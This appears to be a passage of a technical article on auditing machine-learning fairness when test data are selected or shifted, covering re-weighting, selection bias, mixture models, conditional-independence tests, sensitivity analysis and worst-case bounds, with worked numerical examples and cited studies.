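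White defendants had a recorded false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%. The gap in false positives could be smaller than recorded only if COMPAS had rated at most 23% of the hidden reoffenders high-risk, and the gap in false negatives only if it had rated at least 52% of them high-risk. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one gap would be larger than in the arrest data. Equal reoffending would not make the imbalance disappear, although the critics' argument might suggest that it would.

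These calculations do not show that 12% is the right figure, and no re-weighting of arrest records could produce the right one. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) likewise notes that a model can appear to satisfy a fairness metric when the metric has inherited bias from a substitute label. Arrests for violent crime may be a better label, since Fogliato and colleagues report that limited evidence suggests uneven enforcement has little effect on them. But *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that these arrests are less common than arrests in general. An auditor who used them would have fewer positives in each group, and weighting would reduce their effective number further.

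### Selection by outcome or by unrecorded judgement

Sometimes the label affects who enters the test set. Medical researchers often collect equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, although most people in the target population are healthy. If they sample at random from the sick and from the healthy within each group, the result is label shift, and the raw TPR is correct. Re-weighting by features would distort it, as the high-and-low-score example shows.

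Human screeners can cause a similar problem without seeing the outcome. Suppose group b has 200 loan applicants. 100 have good credit files, and 90 of them would repay. The other 100 have thin files. 50 of these are strong applicants, of whom 45 would repay, and 50 are weak, of whom 5 would. In the past, a loan officer approved everyone with a good file but interviewed the rest and approved only the strong ones. The model under audit approves good files and rejects thin ones.

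| Group b | Repayers with good files | Repayers with thin files | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 90 | 50 | 0.64 |
| Test set, unweighted | 90 | 45 | 0.67 |
| Test set, weighted by file | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |

The test set contains only half of the thin-file applicants, so each gets twice the weight of an applicant with a good file. But it already contains 45 of the 50 thin-file repayers, because the officer was good at recognising them. Doubling their weight makes the model appear to reject far more creditworthy people than it does. If the officer had approved everyone in group a, and group a had the same mix of applicants, the model's TPR for group a would be 0.64 with or without weights. The true gap between the groups would be zero, but the raw gap would favour group b by about 2 points and the weighted gap would favour group a by 14.

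Weighting by the information in the file does more harm the better the officer was at predicting repayment from unrecorded information. If the officer had relied only on the file, or chosen at random, the same weights would correct the test set.

Selection can also hide unfairness completely. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) considers an audit that has labels only for people the audited policy accepted. Because the policy accepted everyone in the test set, the TPR is 1 in both groups and the equal opportunity gap is always zero. Re-weighting can't change this, because the numerator and denominator of the weighted TPR are identical whatever the weights.

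Filling in the missing labels with predictions introduces a different error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, for the difference between groups in the share of qualified people, this error depends on each group's rejection rate multiplied by the prediction error among its rejected members. Equal prediction errors therefore cancel only if the rejection rates are equal too. For example, if the predictions overstate the qualified share of rejected people by 10 points in both groups, and the policy rejects 60% of one group and 30% of the other, the estimated difference is off by 3 points.

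Re-weighting can also miss errors in calibration. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model whose scores equal the true chance of a positive label in the selected data, given the model's inputs. If selection depends only on the recorded features or the group, a version of the model that uses group membership remains calibrated in the full population. If selection depends only on the label, the scores become wrong, but a given score still means the same risk in every group. If selection depends on the label together with features or group, the same score no longer means the same risk in every group. For example, suppose positives in group b are twice as likely as negatives to enter the test set, while in group a they are equally likely. A score of 0.5 that is correct for both groups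 in the test set then means a 50% risk in group a and a 33% risk in group b in the full population. Feature weights cannot reveal this difference, because they don't change the share of positives among people with the same features. Pfohl and colleagues warn that weighted evaluation may be invalid under selection bias unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how selection worked.

Hospital records show why those assumptions are hard to check. Ulichney and Coston estimated a model's error on four outcomes that depend on laboratory tests, such as a raised level of BNP, a marker of heart trouble. Each outcome is known only for patients whose clinicians ordered the test. At two of the three hospitals whose patients differed from the source, a method that corrected only for missing labels gave a significantly lower error estimate for BNP than one that also corrected for the difference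 in patients. The second method accounts for more of the known changes, but its estimate could still be wrong if clinicians ordered tests because of something they saw and did not record. Nobody has results for the tests that clinicians did not order, so the estimates can't be checked against the true error. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats an algorithm's errors in this situation as only partially identified, meaning that the data narrow them to a range.

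The raw figure can also mislead. Goel and colleagues trained a classifier with a fairness constraint on COMPAS data from which past decisions had removed some people. The gap between groups in false negative rates was 0.6 points on the training data and 9.9 points on the test data. Overfitting may explain part of the difference, but a raw audit of the filtered cases would have missed a large gap.

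### Letting features and labels shift together

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues developed a method that does not require the auditor to choose between covariate shift and label shift. They assume that positives and negatives each consist of several hidden types. Qualified applicants, for example, might include salaried workers, farmers and recent graduates. Each type has the same distribution of features in the test set and the target, and in every group, but the proportions of the types and the prevalence of positives can differ. The features of qualified people can therefore shift, and so can the chance that a person with given features is qualified.

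Each type has a normal distribution, so the whole population is a Gaussian mixture. The fitting method, expectation–maximization, starts with a guess at the types. It calculates the probability that each person belongs to each type, using the label where there is one. It then uses those probabilities to update the types' averages, spreads and proportions, and repeats the two steps until the model settles. For a labelled positive in group b with features x, the weight is

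(density of x among group b's positives in the target) / (density of x among group b's positives in the test set)

Multiplying the model's decision on each of group b's labelled positives by its weight, then averaging the results, estimates the TPR. The same calculation on the labelled negatives, which have their own weights, estimates the FPR. The PPV can then be calculated from these two rates and the estimated prevalence.

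In a second version, the denominator is the density among all positives in the test set, regardless of group, and the average includes all of them. In the urban–rural example, the estimate for group b would also use group a's 1,000 qualified cases. It would still be 0.69, but its standard error would fall from 0.079 to about 0.024 if the auditor divided by the sum of the weights. The auditor also would not need to know the groups of the labelled cases, as long as the target sample records group membership.

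Borrowing is risky if the groups differ in ways the types don't capture. If the model approved only 40% of group b's qualified rural people, the group's true TPR would be 0.55. An auditor who treated rural people as one type would get 0.68 from the pooled cases, because most of those cases come from group a. Using only group b's cases would give the right answer on average, but with much more noise.

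### How well the mixture method works

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues tested both versions on simulated datasets of 25,000 people with two or eight features. As selection bias increased, errors in the corrected fairness gaps rose only slightly, while those in the uncorrected gaps reached 0.25 to 0.4. Using the mixture's true parameters instead of estimated ones reduced the error a little further, so most of the remaining error did not come from estimating those parameters.

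Both versions reduced the error in every setting, but the one that uses a single group's labels is more sensitive to the size of the minority group. In the hardest setting, 10% of people had labels, and the minority group made up 5% of those, or about 125 people. For the gaps in TPR and FPR, the single-group version did slightly worse than an earlier method by Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), which uses unlabelled data to reduce noise but does not account for selection bias. The version that pools all the labels still did better than the earlier method.

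These results show what the method can do when its assumptions are true. The simulated people came from Gaussian mixtures with types shared across groups, and the researchers gave the method the correct number of types. An auditor would have to choose that number by cross-validation. The fitting procedure is also sensitive to its starting values, so two auditors could get different weights from the same data.

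The researchers then applied the pooled version to MutPred2, which predicts whether a missense variant, a small genetic change, causes disease. The labelled cases came from ClinVar, a database of variants that laboratories have classified as harmful or benign. ClinVar often omits the patient's ancestry for privacy reasons, so an ordinary fairness audit was impossible. The target sample came from gnomAD, a catalogue of variants in the general population. Of the 1,458,756 variants with usable frequency data, 851,704 each appeared in only one ancestry group. The researchers reduced MutPred2's features to 16 summary variables and fitted eight types each of harmful and benign variants.

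Variants from non-Finnish Europeans were compared with those from four other ancestry groups on three metrics at three score thresholds, for a total of 36 comparisons. The largest gaps were small.

| Metric | Comparison group | European | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | African or African American | 0.566 | 0.555 | 0.011 |
| False positive rate | African or African American | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.005 |
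| Positive predictive value | Middle Eastern | 0.840 | 0.820 | 0.020 |

All 36 rates were higher for the European variants, and 15 of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues conclude that the evidence of unfairness is minimal because the differences are small. That is reasonable if the model is right, but small gaps are weaker evidence here than in an ordinary audit, because every group's error rates come from the same labelled variants and the method assumes that harmful variants in every ancestry group are mixtures of the same eight types. If under-studied populations have a type of harmful variant that ClinVar lacks, the fitted model has to assign those variants to other types, and the audit could miss errors specific to them.

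The ClinVar labels may also be biased. The study's thresholds are the scores at which MutPred2 counts as supporting, moderate or strong evidence that a variant is harmful, so some ClinVar classifications may rely partly on tools like MutPred2. This would make MutPred2's error rates look lower than they are.

The mixture model also relies on an assumption about shape. In the high-and-low-score example, no method could distinguish label shift from covariate shift using the available data. A Gaussian mixture can do so with richer features, but only because it assumes that each type keeps its shape and label, and then finds the proportions that best fit the target sample. If real types have other shapes, it may attribute a change to the wrong label. It also cannot detect a recession in which applicants have the same files but repay less often. The target sample would look unchanged, so the weights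 would stay close to 1 and the method would return the old error rates.

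## What does it mean to re-weight one group to resemble another?

So far, the weights have made a test set resemble the people a model will serve, in order to estimate the gap those people actually face. An auditor can also use the same arithmetic to make one group resemble another, which instead estimates the gap that would remain if the groups had the same mix of features.

In the target population of the urban–rural example, the true positive rate (TPR) is 0.84 in group a, which is 80% urban, and 0.69 in group b, which is 30% urban. If the auditor re-weights group a to be 30% urban, its TPR also becomes 0.69 and the gap disappears. Location therefore accounts for the whole gap, but people in the target population still face a gap of 0.15. If the labelled cases don't represent the target population, the auditor also has to weight them to match it, and multiply those weights by the ones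 that make group a resemble group b.

### Comparing a group with a re-weighted population

Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population. The auditor picks a control variable V, which can be the features, the label or the model's score, and estimates each person's probability of belonging to the group given V. Using those probabilities as weights gives the population the group's distribution of V. The statistic is

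T = (metric in the group) − (metric in the whole population, weighted by P(group | V))

Suppose groups a and b are the same size and half the people in each location are qualified. The unweighted population has a TPR of 0.765, which is 7.5 percentage points above group b's. An urban person has a 27% chance of belonging to group b, and a rural person has a 78% chance. Weighting each person by that chance makes the population 30% urban, which lowers its TPR to 0.69 and brings T to zero.

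If people with the same V have the same joint distribution of scores and labels in every group, then the score and label are independent of group given V, and T must be zero apart from sampling error. A value of T clearly different from zero is evidence against this conditional independence. A value of zero is weaker evidence for it, because a difference between groups at one value of V can cancel a difference at another.

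The choice of V determines what the test checks. If V is the features and the model uses nothing else, people with the same V get the same score, so only their labels can differ. The test then checks whether people with the same features are equally likely to have a positive label in every group. If V is the score, the test checks whether people with the same score have the same risk in every group, a criterion called sufficiency.

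These weights are fairly stable because none can exceed 1. The weighted population's effective sample size is therefore at least about as large as the group. Weighting one group directly to another means dividing by a probability that may be close to zero, which Pfohl and colleagues warn can produce extreme weights.

### Which control removes the gap

Like a source and a target, two groups can differ by covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of features differs, but the chance of a positive label given the features is the same. Under label shift, prevalence differs, but the distribution of features given the label is the same. Pfohl and colleagues add outcome shift, where the features have the same distribution but the chance of a positive label given the features differs, and presentation shift, where prevalence is the same but the distribution of features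 among positives or negatives differs.

The table shows which controls are guaranteed to remove a gap. The "best" model is one whose score equals the true chance of a positive label given its inputs.

| How the groups differ | Any model that ignores group | Best model that ignores group | Best model that uses group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Features | Features or score | Features or score |
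| Label shift | Label | Label | Score |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | None | None | Score |

Under label shift, controlling for features fails because patients with the same symptoms are more likely to be ill in the group where the disease is more common. Controlling for the label works if the model ignores group, because sick people then have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do healthy people. A model that uses group will normally give higher scores to the group with more disease, so these distributions will differ between the groups.

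Controlling for the score works for the best model that uses group membership, because a given score then corresponds to the same risk in every group. If a model uses group membership but is poorly fitted, no control is guaranteed to work. Without any control, even the best model is not guaranteed to perform equally across groups under any of these structures.

### The simulations and the census tasks

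Pfohl and colleagues simulated each structure with two groups and one feature, training on 50,000 people and testing on 20,000. Under covariate shift, a person with their group's average feature value had a 27% chance of a positive label in one group and a 50% chance in the other. Outcomes with a probability near 50% are the hardest to predict, so even a perfect model would do worse in the second group.

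The results generally matched the theory. For models that ignored group, controlling for the feature removed the difference in log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) under covariate shift. Controlling for the label removed the difference only under label shift, and only if the model ignored group. Controlling for the score removed it when a given score corresponded to the same risk in both groups.

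Controlling for the feature also removed the difference in one further case, even though people with the same feature value had different chances of a positive label in the two groups. In this case, the researchers had moved the groups so far apart that the feature alone could identify the group correctly for about 98% of people. When features predict group this well, the weighted population consists almost entirely of the group itself, so T is close to zero for any model. An auditor should therefore check overlap between the groups before treating a gap as explained.

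The researchers also used Californian census records from 2013 to 2018 for two prediction tasks, comparing racial and ethnic groups.

| | Income above $50,000 | Enrolled in public health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 950,197 | 729,432 |
| Lowest group prevalence | 20% (Hispanic) | 29% (Asian) |
| Highest group prevalence | 50% (White) | 51% (Black) |
| Effect of adding group to the model | Minor improvement | Improvement for nearly every group |
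| Gaps explained by features | To a greater degree | Generally not |

The income features included age, education, occupation and hours worked. People who share these seem to have fairly similar chances of a high income across groups, so covariate shift is a reasonable approximation for that task. It is a poor approximation for public insurance, where group membership carried information that the recorded features lacked. Place of birth was also an income feature and may indicate ethnicity for many immigrants, so limited overlap could explain part of the income result. Nobody knows the true causal graph for either task. The researchers also did not use the census's survey weights, so the results may not describe California as a whole.

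### Comparable with whom?

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, weight both sides of a comparison to a shared population. They designed the method to explain why a model does worse in a new place, but it can also compare two groups. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of people with features x in the two groups, the shared population has shares proportional to

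p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Each member of one group gets a weight proportional to the chance that someone with their features came from the other group, if the two groups were mixed equally. The total weight is therefore large only for features that are common in both groups, and people typical of only one group count for little.

The method splits a gap into three parts. The shared population of qualified members of groups a and b is 58% urban, and its TPR is 0.775 with either group's approval rates. Moving from group a's mix to the shared mix accounts for 6.5 points of the 15-point gap, and moving from the shared mix to group b's accounts for the other 8.5. Different treatment of people in the same location accounts for none of it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two feature terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so their sum is usually more informative.

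If some of the gap remains, how much remains depends on the reference population. Suppose the model approves only 40% of group b's qualified rural people but still approves 60% of group a's.

| Comparison | Reference TPR | Group b's TPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, unweighted | 0.840 | 0.550 | 0.290 |
| Group a weighted to group b's mix | 0.690 | 0.550 | 0.140 |
| Both groups weighted to the shared mix | 0.775 | 0.692 | 0.083 |
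| Group b weighted to group a's mix | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.040 |
| Whole population weighted to group b's mix | 0.581 | 0.550 | 0.031 |

Group b faces a 20-point disadvantage in rural areas and none in urban ones, so the gap in the middle three rows is 20 points multiplied by the rural share. The last row, which is the comparison Pfohl and colleagues use, gives the smallest gap because group b makes up 78% of the rural population and is mostly compared with itself. If group b were only 5% of the population, the same treatment would produce a gap of 0.118. Their statistic is therefore better for testing whether a difference exists than for measuring how large it is. When they applied the shared-population weights to their simulations, the conclusions were largely the same.

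A gap between comparable people can also come from a missing feature. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict employment without using education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They attributed 6.3 points of the drop, with a standard error of about 1 point, to a difference in employment between the two states among people with the same recorded features. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and a new model that included education reached 70% accuracy there. A gap that remains after weighting may likewise reflect something the auditor did not record.

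### Does an explained gap still matter?

Researchers disagree about what follows when a gap disappears. One position is that the raw gap was poor evidence of a faulty model. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and approves anyone with at least a 50% chance. Applicants have a 90%, 60% or 30% chance, split 60:20:20 in one group and 20:20:60 in the other. Among 100 applicants from each group, the lender approves 66 of 72 repayers in the first and 30 of 48 in the second. The TPRs are 0.92 and 0.63, even though the lender's predictions are perfectly calibrated and it treats people with the same risk identically. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality, and argues that differences in error rates reflect the shapes of the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

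Researchers have had a dispute of this kind over chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that models wrongly labelled scans "no finding" more often for some groups, including Black patients, female patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They warned that these patients could go untreated. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that differences in age and disease prevalence would produce such gaps when every group has the same threshold. In one of the datasets, "no finding" applied to 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of those under 40.

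In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues resampled two test sets to balance race and control for age and disease prevalence. Resampling draws some cases more often than others, so on average it has the same effect as weighting. They would have learned little by controlling for everything in the images, because neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy.

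| Test set and error | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, false "no finding" | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, false "no finding" | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| CheXpert, missed pleural effusion | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |

The gap in false "no finding" results disappeared in one dataset and mostly disappeared in the other. The gap in missed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained, so age and prevalence cannot explain it. If the labels are right, these results are good evidence that the composition of the test sets caused most of the "no finding" gap. But software extracted the labels from radiology reports, and Bernhardt and colleagues and Glocker and colleagues warn that resampling cannot correct mislabelled scans. If doctors had missed disease more often in one group, a model could show no gap because it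 repeated their mistakes, or show one because it correctly identified the disease.

### A bad model can pass

A model can be bad even when re-weighting explains the gap between groups. Suppose a lender's model rejects every rural applicant and approves 90% of qualified urban ones. If 80% of qualified applicants in group a are urban, but only 30% in group b, the true positive rate (TPR) is 0.72 in group a and 0.27 in group b, a gap of 45 points. Weighting for location reduces the gap to zero.

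Pfohl and colleagues warn that when the auditor controls for all of a model's features, their own test checks an assumption about the data and does not measure the model's quality. Under covariate shift between groups, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label, and a model that ignores group gives them the same score. The conditional independence therefore holds for any such model, however poor, including one trained on too few rural people to learn which of them would repay.

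Controlling for the score is not a complete safeguard either. Suppose a lender scores people only by the average repayment rate in their location, and those rates are the same in both groups. Each score then means the same risk in both groups, but the lender may reject many creditworthy rural people whom it could have identified from their incomes. The lender in the earlier example, by contrast, knew each applicant's exact chance of repaying. An auditor could tell the two cases apart by training a stronger model with more features and checking whether it identifies more of the creditworthy rural people. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting controlled results alongside the ordinary group figures and using knowledge of how the data arose to choose the controls.

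### The people affected and the choice of controls

The other position in the dispute is that an explained gap can still be unfair. On the original MIMIC-CXR scans, the model wrongly returned "no finding" for 25% of Black patients' scans that showed a finding, compared with 19% of white patients' scans. Such errors would affect real patients if the model were used on them, and resampling doesn't change that. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the gap could harm patients equally whatever its cause. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. They suggest that developers can address differences in age or prevalence by adjusting thresholds or re-weighting the training data, whereas biased labels require experts to label the scans again.

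The control variables may themselves reflect past discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, give the example of criminal records. If police discriminate, equally qualified job applicants can have different records, and a hiring rule that ignores race will still produce racial disparities. An audit that controlled for criminal records would miss these disparities. A field experiment in the 2025 version of their paper showed that racial discrimination can accumulate over several rounds of hiring, so controlling for work experience could hide the effect of earlier rejections.

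An auditor can avoid part of this problem by controlling for risk instead of a list of features. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) proposes comparing how often people with similar risk get a favourable decision, for example Black and white loan applicants who are equally likely to default. A feature then counts only as far as it predicts the outcome. The model that rejects all rural applicants would fail this test if rural people were as likely to repay as urban ones, because it would approve fewer members of group b at the same level of risk. But the auditor has to estimate risk, and an unrecorded variable can distort the estimate. Biased labels are also a problem. Controlling for the risk of arrest, for example, would treat the effect of heavier policing as a legitimate difference between the groups.

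## What can an auditor report when the conditions cannot be checked?

If an auditor reports only a weighted fairness gap, readers can't see that it depends on the stable-label assumption. The auditor can also report how far that assumption would have to fail before the verdict changed, or give a range that holds under weaker assumptions. Both take little work, but they are often less informative than a modest number of new labels.

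### How wrong would the label assumption have to be?

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, let people with the same features have different chances of a positive label in the source and the target. The analyst picks a number η, and the method multiplies the odds of a positive label in the target by e^η. The usual assumption corresponds to η = 0. If m(x) is the chance of a positive label in the source, the chance in the target becomes

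m_η(x) = e^η m(x) / (e^η m(x) + 1 − m(x))

Unlabelled target data cannot reveal η, so the analyst repeats the calculation over a range of values. Steingrimsson and colleagues derive estimators for average losses, such as the Brier score. The true positive rate (TPR) is a ratio of two averages, so an auditor can apply the same tilt to both:

TPR = (target average of Ŷ × m_η(x)) / (target average of m_η(x))

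In the urban–rural example, the features can be location and the model's decision. Group b's approved urban test cases include 72 qualified and 16 unqualified people, so their odds of being qualified are 4.5. The odds are 0.125 for rejected urban cases, 6 for approved rural ones and 0.44 for rejected rural ones. The auditor multiplies all four odds by the same factor and converts the results into shares of qualified people. The auditor then computes the averages by weighting the four kinds of case by their shares of the target population (16.5%, 13.5%, 24.5% and 45.5%, in the same order).

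| Factor for group b's odds (e^η) | Share of group b qualified in the target | Group b's TPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.84 | 0 |

The auditor can find the smallest violation that would reverse the verdict by moving η away from zero until the gap closes. Here the odds would have to fall to a fifth of their test-set value. If the auditor tolerates gaps of up to 5 points, a fall to about two fifths would be enough.

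This calculation leaves group a's TPR at 0.84. If the two groups' odds moved in opposite directions, a factor of about 2.1 in each would close the gap. This assumes that half of group a's test cases are qualified and that the model treats unqualified members of both groups alike. In the target population, 60% of group a and 38% of group b would then be qualified. Changing both groups' odds by the same factor could never close the gap, and 9 points would remain even if everyone's odds fell to a fifth. An auditor should therefore vary η separately for each group, because a recession that hits both groups equally threatens the verdict much less than one that hits only one group.

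Applying a single factor to everyone in a group is also restrictive. If the odds rose for group b's approved members and fell for its rejected ones, a factor of 2.6 would close the gap without any change to group a. About 45% of group b would still be qualified, so checking prevalence would reveal little. The smallest violation therefore depends on which patterns of violation the auditor considers, so the report should name those patterns.

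Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing the range of η from outside knowledge of the target's prevalence. If an auditor estimated from a credit bureau's figures that between 45% and 55% of group b would repay, the gap under the single-factor calculation would be about 11 to 19 points.

They demonstrate the method on heart patients who had surgery. The source group had declined to join a randomised trial, and the target group had joined it. Among the source patients, 18.6% died within ten years. When they let the target's death rate range from half to double that figure, η ranged from −0.95 to 1.25 and the model's estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. An auditor therefore needs fairly tight limits on prevalence to learn much about a model's performance from this analysis.

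The auditor also needs an interval at each value of η to account for sampling error. Steingrimsson and colleagues obtain these intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples. In the urban–rural example, the 95% interval for the weighted gap already includes zero at η = 0, so the verdict would be uncertain even if the labels were perfectly stable.

### Bounds for people nobody tested

If the test set contains no rural members of group b, the auditor has no odds to adjust for them, but can still bound the group's true positive rate (TPR). Suppose 70% of the group's qualified people in the target population are rural, and the model approves 90% of the qualified urban people. The urban people then contribute 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the group's TPR. The qualified rural people contribute nothing if the model rejects them all and 0.70 if it approves them all, so the TPR lies between 0.27 and 0.97. Group a's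 TPR is 0.84, so the gap could range from 13 percentage points in group b's favour to 57 against it.

This range is as wide as the untested share of the qualified people, so more urban test cases would not narrow it. A report should also add sampling error at both ends.

The auditor can narrow the range by running the model on rural people in the target, which doesn't require their labels. Suppose half of these rural people are qualified and the model approves 35% of them all. Even if everyone it approved were qualified, it would have approved only 70% of the qualified rural people. The upper limit therefore falls from 0.97 to 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.76. The gap is now between 8 and 57 points, so the auditor can conclude that the model disadvantages group b.

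That conclusion requires an outside estimate of how many rural people are qualified. If the auditor knew only that half of the urban members were qualified and that 70% of the whole group was rural, the limits would be 0.22 and 0.96, and the auditor could not tell the direction of the gap.

### Bounds when decision-makers knew more than the data

In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) use a similar counting argument to audit decisions about who receives a scarce treatment. They ask what share of the people who would die without the treatment receive it. This rate resembles a TPR, with treatment in place of a positive prediction and "would die untreated" as the positive label. It is hard to measure because nobody observes what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, and doctors may have chosen them using information missing from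 the records.

Byun and colleagues estimate the untreated risk from a period before the treatment existed. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived anyway, so 40 to 50 of the 90 patients who needed treatment received it, or 44% to 56%. Byun and colleagues calculate these limits separately for patients with different recorded features and average them, which gives a narrower range than the overall totals would. The method allows doctors to rely on unrecorded information to any extent, but it assumes that, given the recorded features, the risk of dying untreated stays the same after the treatment arrives. It also assumes that the patients in need within each group have the same mix of features in both periods.

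They applied it to the antiviral drug Paxlovid, using data on eligible outpatients from an American database of more than 7 million confirmed COVID-19 patients. The bounds were useless here. Death was rarer than treatment, so the treated patients could have included all of those who would have died without the drug, or none of them.

To get a narrower range, Byun and colleagues limit the influence of unrecorded information with a parameter γ. Among patients with the same recorded features, the chance of treatment for those who would die without it can be between 1/γ and γ times the chance for those who would survive without it. At γ = 1, unrecorded information has no influence. The ranges for Black and white patients' treatment rates did not overlap up to γ = 1.11, and those for Black and Asian patients did not overlap up to γ = 1.21, with Black patients receiving the drug less often in both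 comparisons.

These limits look small because the two ranges widen towards each other. When deaths are rare, each range runs from roughly the group's treatment rate divided by γ to that rate multiplied by γ. The ranges therefore overlap unless the ratio of the higher rate to the lower exceeds γ², which is 1.23 for the first comparison and 1.46 for the second.

As a benchmark, Byun and colleagues calculated how much diabetes, a known risk factor, changed a patient's predicted chance of treatment when the other recorded features stayed the same. The largest change was by a factor of 1.09. They conclude that only an unrecorded influence stronger than diabetes could explain the disparities. This conclusion is reasonably secure for the comparison with Asian patients, but 1.11 is barely above 1.09, and several weaker influences could together exceed it. New virus variants or vaccination could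 also have changed the untreated risk between the two periods, unless the recorded features captured their effects.

### Worst-case guarantees

A worst-case guarantee limits the gap over a whole set of possible target populations. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, let the auditor set a separate limit on how far each group may shift. Under covariate shift, they show that the selection-rate gap can grow by at most the sum, over the two groups, of

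√(β(1 − β) × variance of the weights)

where β is the group's selection rate in the source. This works because the change in a selection rate equals the covariance between the weights and the decisions, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations.

The bound can be very loose. In the urban–rural example, the model selects 51% of each group in the test set. Group a's weights do not vary, but the variance of group b's weights is 1.56, so the bound allows the gap to grow by up to 62 points. It grows by only 10, because the model selects 41% of group b in the target. An auditor with a target sample would measure the selection rates directly, so the bound is useful mainly when no such sample exists.

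For equal opportunity, Chen and colleagues find the lowest and highest possible TPR for each group, then use these to calculate the largest possible gap. If group a's TPR could lie between 0.80 and 0.88 and group b's between 0.60 and 0.90, the gap could reach 28 points.

Their bound for label shift is much tighter. The TPR gap does not change, and the selection-rate gap grows by at most the sum, over the groups, of each group's change in prevalence times the difference between its TPR and its false positive rate (FPR). In the earlier example, where a disease's prevalence rose from 20% to 40% in one group, the bound is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points, which is exactly how much the gap grew.

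Chen and colleagues compared the bounds with results on about 1.6 million American census records. Their models predicted income, and they compared women with men. When they moved a model from one state to another, the covariate-shift bound on the selection-rate gap was useful for only some decision thresholds. When they moved a model from 2014 data to 2018 data in the same state, the label-shift bound overestimated the change but had the right order of magnitude.

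Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, measure a shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. They calculate the largest gap over all populations within a chosen distance δ of the test set. People's features may change within each combination of group and label, but the share of people in each combination stays fixed. The method also assumes the recorded labels are correct.

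In the simplest version, no person's features may move by more than δ, so only people close to the decision threshold can receive a different decision. If 5% of one group's positives lie within δ below the threshold and 5% of the other group's lie within δ above it, the TPR gap can shift by 10 points in the first group's favor. Another version limits the average movement across the whole population. A small group is then harder to certify, because in the worst case all the movement occurs in that group, where each changed decision has a larger effect on the TPR.

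Ehyaei and colleagues ran 10,000 trials on home-equity credit data, each with 1,000 sampled cases and δ = 0.01, and found that the worst-case gap usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset. Those trials mainly tested protection against sampling variation. A δ large enough to cover the difference between urban and rural applicants could allow so many decisions to change that the guarantee would be useless. The method seems better suited to small disturbances, such as slight changes in measurement, than to a different patient mix.

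Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, use a worst case to train a model rather than to bound the unfairness of an existing one. During training, an imaginary adversary assigns labels to the target population and tries to make the model's predictions look as bad as possible. The labels must match certain averages from the source data and an estimate of each group's share of positives. The algorithm penalises unfairness measured on those labels. In tests on four datasets with three sampling schemes each, the method had the smallest TPR gap on target data in 10 of 12 cases. This is some evidence that the method trains fairer models, but it does not give an auditor an interval for a model already in use.

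All of these methods still depend on assumptions. The auditor has to choose how large a shift to allow, and the covariate-shift results of Chen and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues require stable labels. An auditor who doubts that the labels are stable cannot rely on those guarantees.

### How many target labels are enough?

Labels from a random sample of each group in the target make both the weights and the assumption behind them unnecessary. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of positives required in each group is about

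n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [TPR_a(1 − TPR_a) + TPR_b(1 − TPR_b)] / gap²

With TPRs of 0.84 and 0.69, this gives 7.85 × (0.134 + 0.214) / 0.0225, or about 122 labelled positives per group. If half of each group is positive, the auditor needs to label about 244 people per group. If only 10% are positive, that rises to 1,220. The auditor should sample each group separately, because at the same 10% rate, sampling the population without regard to group would take about 24,400 labels in total if one group made up 5% of the population. Detecting a smaller gap of 5 points, between TPRs of 0.84 and 0.79, would take about 940 positives per group.

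An auditor who already trusts the old figure for group a can use the whole labelling budget for group b. About 78 new positives from group b would then give 80% power, compared with about 228 re-weighted positives from the old source. The new labels would also reveal a change in P(Y | X, A), which re-weighting cannot do.

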